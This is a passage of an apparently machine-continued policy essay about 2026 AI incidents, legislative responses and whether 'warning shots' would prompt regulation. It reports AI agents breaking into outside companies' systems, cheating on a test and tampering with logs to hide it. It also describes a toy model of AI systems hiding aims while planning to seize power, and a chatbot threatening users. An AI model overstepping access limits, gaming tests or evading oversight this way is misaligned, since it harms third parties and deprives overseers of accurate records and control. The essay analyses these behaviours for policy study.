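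The episode also changed how other companies released their models. An administration official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government first. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The system was still officially voluntary, but it had become harder for companies to refuse. In Europe, politicians took the suspension as a reason to build AI that Washington could not switch off.

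### Do victims and narrow remedies bring faster rules?

These episodes only partly support the idea that identifiable victims produce binding rules sooner than evidence of general danger does. The chatbot deaths and the Grok images led to industry-wide rules within 14 months. The espionage campaign led to none, Mythos led to a voluntary framework, and Europe's duties for general-purpose models took 32 months. But China regulated generative AI within nine months of ChatGPT's release without a comparable victim.

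Four California bills help distinguish the effect of having victims to point to from the effect of proposing a narrow remedy. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Supporters of both bills pointed to young people who had been hurt, but Newsom thought AB 1064 was so broad that it might keep children from using companion chatbots at all.

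Newsom treated bills about catastrophic risk similarly. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for the most expensive models and let the state sue over serious harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. No well-known victim's case prompted SB 53, but it took effect on the same day as SB 243.

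In both pairs of bills, the narrower one became law, whether or not there had been victims. But these are only a handful of decisions by one governor, and it is easier to call a bill narrow once it has passed. Victims may still have affected the timing. SB 243 took effect 11 months after it was introduced, while SB 53 took effect almost two years after SB 1047 was introduced.

The European omnibus fits the same pattern. It banned one kind of image while postponing much broader duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months, partly because the technical standards for those duties were not ready.

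Existing legal powers affected how quickly governments acted more than victims or narrowness did. Italy restricted ChatGPT in four months and the United States suspended Fable 5 in a day, both without passing new laws. Britain could act within about a month of the Grok scandal because Parliament had already approved the offence.

### Did these incidents change public opinion?

Polls taken before and after an event can show whether opinion changed, but it is harder to show that the event caused the change. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 38 percent of about 11,000 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In August 2023, 52 percent of a similar sample were. The earlier survey is a reasonable baseline even though ChatGPT was already out, because the figure in 2021 was 37 percent.

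Pew's question measured worry, however, and people can worry about AI without supporting a particular law. Pew also had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of ChatGPT, and prominent researchers' public warnings about AI in the meantime may also have raised concern. The figure was still about 50 percent in 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit had made the news. The lawsuit may still have affected support for regulating companion chatbots, because Pew asked about AI in general.

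A survey experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about either an AI incident or something unrelated, then ask both groups whether they support a specific rule. They would need to ask again some weeks later to see whether the effect lasted. A planner could have learned little about Fable 5 from even a large, lasting effect, because officials suspended it before most of the public had heard of the bypass.

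## What did governments do after AI agents broke into other companies in 2026?

During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Many people who work on AI safety had expected something like this, and some had hoped it would lead to regulation. By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed many bills, six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Democrats had won both houses of Congress. But Congress had passed none of the AI safety bills, and no binding federal rule dealt specifically with agents that act without authorization.

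### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports how Chris Painter, president of the AI testing nonprofit METR, later described the test to senators. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had also worked out how to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

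Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter in which ten House members say OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own model was responsible. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar events. OpenAI also acknowledged that in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, one of its agents had opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. None of these events is known to have injured anyone, so legislators could not name victims the way they had after the chatbot suicides.

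### Official reactions up to December

| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Legal force by 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | None |
| 3 September | Two House members unveil the Stop Rogue AI Act | None |
| 9 September | California enacts a law on independent AI auditors | Binding, in California only |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Can seek evidence but not set rules |
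| 15 September | Ten House members ask their leaders to act | None |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | A political agreement |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing, and an official confirms a Federal Trade Commission probe | No new rule |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | New Congress sits from January 2027 |
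| November | House members launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | None |
| 3 December | Officials and companies set dates for carrying out the accord | Voluntary |

The White House accord deals fairly directly with what went wrong in July, but nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. They later agreed on deadlines with officials, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. It should also announce how it will keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January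 2027.

If the companies keep to this timetable, the standards will arrive about six and a half months after the Hugging Face break-in became public. But the companies hire their own auditors and face no penalty under the accord for missing a date. The administration had been stricter in June, when it forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

Existing law offers some ways to hold a developer responsible, though courts have hardly begun to apply it to AI agents. Hacking is a crime, but Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that criminal laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to software. He thought that negligence law, product liability law, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s enforcement of the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices might work. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was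 investigating several AI developers. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu explains that the group wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Such an order would be binding, but only on OpenAI. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

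Australia held its own hearing. The break-ins also raised the possibility of an international crisis. At a summit in late September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports the researcher Christopher LaRoche's argument for such a channel. If agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government could show that it had not ordered an attack. In November, analysts were still asking what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Like the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl, the channel is for warnings and does not limit what each country may build.

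### Would the proposed laws have prevented the break-ins?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done at Hugging Face, so a kill switch would have been little use unless the company had also watched them closely enough to know when to use it.

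The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on monitoring AI agents. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), its main provision would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write standards for organizations that use agents. Under the standards, these organizations would keep an inventory of their agents, verify what the agents do, and store logs that nobody can alter. The log requirement fits the July case well, since OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with logs. However, the standards would be voluntary for most organizations, and NIST would have a year to write them. Even if Congress had passed the bill the day it appeared, the standards might not have come out until September 2027.

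The Frontier Act would go further by requiring audits and incident reports from the largest developers and letting the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide to the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, this power would extend to models a company was still developing or using internally. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and the voluntary pre-release reviews that Trump set up in June could easily miss an accident at that stage. But the audits and reports would have been more useful in the Hugging Face case than the emergency power, which probably would not have applied because it is hard to call that break-in an imminent catastrophe.

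Other proposals would assign liability for the damage. Hawley wants to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Liability gives developers a reason to test more carefully, but also a reason not to report incidents that nobody else has noticed. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, was already worried that companies might never report many incidents.

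Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the broadest remedy, a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal agency has safety rules in place. Their proposal would have covered the kind of model OpenAI was testing and much other AI development.

### Which reactions did the break-ins cause?

Several of these measures were under way before the break-ins. Illinois's SB 315, a state law on the safety of advanced AI, was signed before July. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, written in early June, says that Anthropic supported the Illinois measure and that OpenAI wanted Congress to build on it. It also says that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were about to release a draft of what became the Frontier Act. Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill for a federal AI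 testing programme in September 2025.

The idea for California's law on AI auditors also predates the break-ins. State legislators introduced two bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, in February 2025, about 17 months before the Hugging Face break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the auditor law on 9 September 2026, and OpenAI announced its support at about the same time. The break-ins may have influenced the final wording or made the law easier for Newsom and OpenAI to accept.

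The new federal bills on agents are better evidence that the hack had an effect. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a week after Hugging Face disclosed the hack, and *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to it. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act also cited the hack, and Hawley's investigation was about it.

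The hardest case is a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Two days later *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) recounts that the people who told Semafor about the negotiations said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

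That cannot be the whole explanation, because the senators already had the proposal. In late July, several weeks before Coxon resigned, Thune said he had already spent "quite a while" on the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). His aides also said that it built on a bill he and Klobuchar had got through a committee in the previous Congress. Coxon may have made the senators hurry, but by 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not manage to introduce anything before the election.

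Coxon's resignation seems to have alarmed Congress as a whole more than the break-in had. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals that week, almost eight weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. One policy adviser thought it was the first time most politicians had heard directly from an AI researcher. Coxon's reason for quitting, that the technology could kill everyone, is easier to follow than a technical account of agents sharing files.

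But other employees of the two companies had voiced safety concerns before, and The Korea Times notes that the reaction to Coxon was broader. The break-ins may be one reason. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Perhaps neither event would have had the same effect alone. Models had also become more capable, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the alarm.

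### What held Congress back

President Trump's opposition was the biggest obstacle. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that the companies could "self-police" and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium.

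Senators had the same argument about China at the September hearing. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. His point is a good reason to think China would control its agents, but it is a weaker answer to Ernst, because China could do that and still develop more capable ones. Ernst's argument has much less force against the narrower bills, because requiring American companies to report incidents or protect their logs would not make them pause.

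Congress also had little time to act, because the alarm over Coxon began just before the House's last week in session ahead of the November elections. The ten House members wrote on 15 September that Congress should respond to "these warning shots" before a catastrophe happened. Johnson then cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, tried to get around the shortage of time with a bill for a kill switch that companies would control. He told Semafor that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably afterwards too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

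Even lawmakers who wanted a federal law disagreed about whether it should preempt state laws, replacing the states' own rules on the same subject. Developers favor preemption because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The Frontier Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. This lost it support among some Democrats and AI safety advocates, who feared that a weak federal law would cancel stronger state ones. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption for that reason. A similar dispute helped delay federal oil spill legislation for fourteen years, until the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

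*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that, after the election, Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act to preempt only weaker state laws. States could then keep their stricter ones. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to it. The changes could win Democratic votes but lose the Republican ones Trahan would need to overcome a filibuster or a veto.

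Some Democrats wanted a special House committee on AI, but incoming heads of existing committees lobbied against it because they would lose influence. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not said whether he supported one. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus avoids conflict with existing committees because it cannot approve bills. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and, when an AI system fails, to find out quickly what happened so that they can advise Congress on a response. This is a little like the standing investigators that scholars of regulation recommend, but a caucus cannot force a company to hand over its records.

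House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review (2026). The companies can ignore the request, but from January, House committees under a Democratic majority will be able to follow it with subpoenas.

New laws will be harder to pass. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Newsweek, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone votes and every Democrat agrees. Sanders thinks Trump may still be persuadable, since he "changes his mind every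 day" (quoted in McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). Trump has said that he favours kill switches, so a narrow bill on those is more likely than a ban on superintelligence.

Four and a half months is not long to wait for a law. Congress took eight months to pass one after the sulfanilamide deaths and 17 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so a statute in 2027 would still be fairly quick. But as of early December, the Associated Press report *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, carried by WPXI, found no clear consensus on what a law should include.

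### Were voters worried about rogue agents?

Many people called the November vote an AI election. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said "AI and data centers" was a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so someone angry about electricity bills and someone afraid of rogue agents would have given the same answer.

The evidence about data centres is more direct. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, and William Lawrence, a Democrat, won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres. People can see them being built near their homes and may pay more for power because of them. A town can refuse planning permission for a data centre but can't do much about how OpenAI tests its models, so a lack of local measures on rogue agents doesn't show that voters were unconcerned about them.

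Polls are the main evidence on whether the break-ins affected the election, and they aren't specific enough. In September, 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", but someone might say so because of jobs, schools or deepfakes. When Sanders listed what worries people about AI, he named jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, found that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who supported AI safety, but that term can cover almost anything, and the group has an interest in a high number. A better poll would have asked about data centres and agents separately, and whether either had changed people's votes. There is good reason to think that data centres affected the election, but only weak evidence that the break-ins did.

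Concern about data centres has also led to a binding federal rule. On 3 December Trump signed a law under which new data centres must have plans to pay for any increase in electricity demand or build their own power supply. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) explains that the law's main purpose is to make federal permits faster, and the White House expects it to lead to more data centres. Trump praised the cooperation between the parties. Senators had introduced the bill only in September, and it could pass quickly because it gave worried voters some protection and gave the industry much of what it wanted, a combination that none of the agent bills offered him.

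### Why limits on chip exports got further

While the AI safety bills were stuck, Congress nearly passed strict limits on selling AI chips to China. The push followed a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's large customers, already faced allegations of helping get restricted chips into China. Jensen Huang admitted an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened.

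Congress already had three bills that, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, had been in the works for months and needed few changes. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress could pass the three bills without separate votes by adding them to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December, five weeks after the story broke, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to this. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so the limits were still not law.

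The Commerce Department acted faster, using powers it already had. On 16 November it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and a week later it added Megaspeed to a list of companies that face export restrictions. Both measures were binding, but neither would have stopped an OpenAI agent from breaking into anyone's computer.

The chip limits advanced and the agent rules did not, but the fact that only the chip limits had been drafted does not fully explain the difference. The Frontier Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill were also ready in September, and Congress could have attached an AI safety measure to the same defence bill if its leaders had agreed on one. A chip bill had also been ready the year before, but Nvidia, with help from the White House, persuaded Congress to take it out of the defence bill.

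Between those two attempts, Nvidia lost much of its influence. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, argues that Nvidia had been the most effective opponent of the limits and became the clearest example of why they are needed. Republican leaders also had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. Supporters of chip limits say the limits would hold China back, whereas opponents of AI safety rules say those rules would help China. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get the chips that the AI Overwatch Act would block.

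## Would a warning come early enough to act on?

Many early writers on AI safety expected no useful warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates this view with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought an AI system might go very quickly from seeming safe to being out of control. If so, governments would have nothing to react to until it was too late. The break-ins of 2026 make that view harder to believe, since AI agents attacked real companies without causing a catastrophe. But a warning is useful only if people understand it and a response takes effect in time.

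### Why weaker systems might fail first

Because companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, an AI system with unintended aims may have to act before its developers retrain or replace it. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that such a system might make a clumsy attempt while it is still too weak to succeed. Its abilities may also be uneven, so it could be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether it will get caught.

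In a toy model that has circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, 1,000 AI systems are all planning to seize power, and each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance. Each system estimates how long it needs, and the estimates follow a bell curve centred on ten years with a standard deviation of two years. Most systems will wait about ten years, but the most overconfident one will typically act after three or four. With only three systems, the first attempt would typically come after about eight years.

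The model assumes the systems make their mistakes independently. If they were copies of one AI model, they might all make the same mistake, and none would act much earlier than the rest. They might also share information with each other, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Governments would also need less foresight after a warning, because legislators could respond to a failure that had happened instead of imposing costs to prevent a harm that nobody has seen. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei expressing a similar view, that much stronger action might be justified if there were stronger evidence of imminent danger and enough detail to write good rules.

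People disagree about how likely a warning is. In the comments on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, a 2022 post by So8res, Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 percent, while elifland put the chance of at least one at 75 percent. Elifland thought a warning was likely but did not expect it to help much. He gave a 50 percent chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan ready, a 35 percent chance that they would have enough influence to get it adopted, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would then make the difference between disaster and a good future. Multiplied together, his four estimates give about a 0.7 percent chance that all of this would happen, though he called the numbers very rough.

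### Would a capable system reveal itself?

The most dangerous system may be the least likely to give a warning. An AI that understands people would shut it down if they learned its aims has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would not make a mistake that let people stop it at the last second.

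Any disaster that people survive would then probably come from a much weaker AI, and they might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, the chatbot's developer could argue that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

Failures in weaker systems could still be useful if they had the same cause as later failures and engineers could find it. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven crews it later sent to land on the moon succeeded. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

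The comparison is a little unfair, because investigators did reconstruct much of what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. But they could understand this and still not know how to train agents that would never do it.

### When alarming events become normal

In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that sometimes called itself Sydney and threatened its users. It could not carry out the threats, so many people shared them as jokes, while Microsoft treated them as a fault to fix. The essayist Gwern Branwen uses this episode in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* to argue that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

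Gwern points out that, by definition, nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so one person may conclude that the danger is real while another concludes that it can't be very serious because everyone is fine. Someone who promises to worry about AI once there has been a warning shot has therefore promised very little. Gwern thinks many industrial accidents happen after workers see a fault, nothing bad follows, and they get used to it. Afterwards, investigators find a long list of warnings that everyone had ignored.

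The Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to imagine a series of worsening incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe only from 0.1 percent to 0.25 percent. The worried group's estimate would fall, apparently because they expected society to respond. These answers were about a hypothetical, and people might react differently to real deaths. Still, if people this careful would disagree about what incidents this severe meant, a small hacking incident is unlikely to settle the argument.

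It may also take a long time to discover that AI was involved. Holly Elmore imagines an AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients because it has decided this would minimize suffering and costs. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on.

Repeated incidents do not always make people complacent. After the *Exxon Valdez* disaster, further oil spills helped keep Congress's attention on the issue. But those spills fouled beaches, while a chatbot's empty threats did no comparable damage, so people may get used to a run of harmless AI incidents more easily.

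### Eight criteria for a useful warning

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the 2026 LessWrong post that compared the cyberattacks on Ukraine and Colonial Pipeline, turns these worries into eight criteria. It grades several kinds of event as passing, failing or uncertain on the first seven. It leaves out the eighth, whether a policy is ready, because that depends little on the event. It does not grade the 2026 break-ins, but its criteria are easy to apply to them.

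| Criterion | What it asks | The 2026 break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Is the event plausible? | Yes, they happened |
| Timely | Would it come while people could still prevent the larger danger? | Probably |
| Visceral | Would it make a strong impression? | Weakly, with no known injuries |
| Sudden | Would its effects come quickly enough to create a shared moment? | Partly, as companies disclosed separate incidents |
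| Unexpected | Would it surprise the people whose minds need to change? | More for legislators than for AI researchers |
| Attribution | Would people see AI as the cause? | Yes |
| Backlash | Would people want to restrain AI development? | Partly |
| Response availability | Is a policy ready, with well-placed supporters? | Partly, with several bills but no agreement |

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would be hard to trace to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might carry no sign of it. The AI developer's records could help, but the developer might have deleted them or might prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models.

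Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash, because success encourages wider use. The US military has been building its Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, since 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. The change has been gradual and partly secret, so it has shocked few people. Ukraine presents its military robots as a way to save soldiers' lives, which may also limit backlash. Film of armed robots confronting a crowd would be more shocking, but the public might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer rather than the companies developing advanced AI.

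A cyberattack that cut off power or water would be visceral by definition, and investigators could sometimes tell that AI had carried it out. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, for example, the speed at which the attackers changed their code pointed to an AI agent. But people have heard warnings about such attacks for years, so an attack might not surprise them. They would most likely demand AI that defends against hackers. If a foreign government were responsible, they might be angry at that government instead.

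Every kind of event in the post has at least one serious weakness, and the post gives this as a reason to doubt that any will lead to an appropriate response. However, almost any event would look unpromising if it had to meet every criterion. An event with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of eight criteria would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting them all. The real chances are not independent, since a sudden event is also more likely to be visceral.

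Past cases also suggest that some of the criteria are helpful but not necessary. The Trump administration suspended Fable 5 before most people had heard about the bypass, so an event doesn't have to be visceral if officials already have the power to act. Governments began negotiating over the ozone layer because of a scientific theory, without a sudden disaster. The public doesn't have to blame the right culprit either, as the invasion of Iraq after the September 2001 attacks showed. *Will there be warning shots?* cites that invasion as a reason to think a minor AI disaster *could* lead to a ban on superintelligence, if people in government already wanted one.

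Public backlash and an early warning are more necessary, but only for a planner who wants to restrain AI before a catastrophe. Getting a rule on reporting incidents takes much less public anger.

The break-ins were a mixed result for the framework. The closest event it grades is a cyberattack on infrastructure, which it expected to make people want more AI for defence. Many of the bills that followed the break-ins would instead have put controls on developers. The post was right to emphasize how an event feels, since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic seems to have alarmed Congress more than a technically remarkable hack did, even though the resignation hurt nobody. Resignations and whistleblowing by AI researchers may therefore deserve as much study as disasters, and the post lists whistleblowing as a subject for later work.

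An event could meet all eight criteria and still not lead to a law, because none of them covers whether opponents can block a response. Trump's opposition and the dispute over state laws did more to stop federal legislation than any feature of the break-ins.

### The argument from COVID-19

Pessimists often point out that COVID-19 killed millions of people and governments still did not do enough to prevent the next pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?* focuses on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. Few laboratories do the riskiest work, and even a small chance that such research had caused the pandemic seemed a good reason to ban it. Yet as of August 2025, it continued with few restrictions in most of the world. Trump ordered limits on US government funding for it in May 2025, but there was little international coordination.

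Governments were much better at responding to the emergency. They paid companies to manufacture vaccines before the trials finished, and regulators authorized the first well-tested vaccine within a year. Congress passed its first COVID-19 funding law two days after a member introduced it. DeLeo and colleagues counted 11 federal laws on the pandemic by the autumn of 2020. Most paid for testing, treatment and economic relief or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none tried to prevent another pandemic.

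That study ended too early to include later reforms. In December 2022 Congress passed a pandemic preparedness law that created a new White House office. Amendments to the World Health Organization's binding health regulations took effect for most countries in September 2025, about five years and eight months after the organization declared an emergency. The amendments, which the United States rejected, created a higher level of alert for pandemics.

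In May 2025, the organization's members also adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that commits countries to do more to prevent outbreaks and share vaccines. Before countries could sign it, members still had to agree on how to share virus samples and the benefits of research on them. The treaty also needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Like the nuclear safety treaty after Chernobyl, it shows that governments can keep working on a problem long after the public has lost interest, though perhaps too slowly to help with AI.

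One case is also weak evidence about governments in general. Suppose governments respond well to either half of all major warnings or a tenth of them. A single failure has a probability of 50 percent if the first is true and 90 percent if the second is, so seeing one should multiply the odds of the pessimistic view by only 1.8.

So8res is Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book that *Will there be warning shots?* accompanies, so his post and that piece are not independent arguments. In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a government can fail at an easy task and still manage a harder one. He thought this point had some force and might justify a 10 percent hope that governments would act sensibly on AI. Others suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the destruction of most chemical weapons as examples of success.

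The examples are less encouraging because those who accepted the limits gave up little. Chemical weapons had proved not very useful against a well-equipped army, and industry could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Another commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Many countries did want nuclear weapons, but the superpowers were mostly restraining other states and kept their own arsenals. With AI, the United States and China would have to restrain themselves, even though the technology is already making their companies a great deal of money.

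COVID-19 was also a poor test of how people react when the cause is clear. Nobody has proved that the virus came from a laboratory, so defenders of gain-of-function research could reasonably deny responsibility, whereas OpenAI could not deny that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. COVID-19 is therefore a better guide to how people would react to an AI-assisted pandemic, whose origin they would also dispute, than to an attack recorded in a developer's own logs.

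### Would leaders treat AI as they treat war?

Some people who worry about AI think pandemics are the wrong comparison. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating medicines or oil tankers because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. The argument goes that if politicians understood this, they would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power and would not need to see a disaster first. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had exploded one.

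This might happen, but it assumes that leaders already believe in the threat, which is what a warning is supposed to achieve. In September 2026, after the break-ins, Trump was still calling the danger a hoax. Some personal risk is not enough either. COVID-19 put Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, in intensive care and Trump in hospital, and neither man made preventing the next pandemic his main cause, although neither had expected the virus to kill everyone.

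Leaders who did believe superintelligence was dangerous might also race to build it first, if they saw it as a powerful weapon. They would have a clear reason to stop only if they thought it would be fatal *whoever* built it. The governments that first understood what an atomic bomb could do tried to build one before their enemies did. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on terms, and they built thousands of weapons.

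### How far could AI advance before a rule takes effect?

Even leaders who want to act need time. One way to estimate what happens to AI in the meantime is to use the length of the tasks it can complete. The testing organization METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and it looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Progress during a delay is then:

growth = 2^(reaction lag ÷ doubling time)

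In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR published a new version of its chart in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the earlier chart showed a doubling every four months and that the new one shows some abilities still improving exponentially.

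| Reaction lag | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Suppose an accident involves a model that can complete eight-hour tasks half the time. If that task length doubles every four months, the best models could do tasks of about 19 hours after five months, 64 hours after a year and 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, after two years. Five months would be an unusually short lag between an accident and a government response, since even the notification treaty after Chernobyl took six months.

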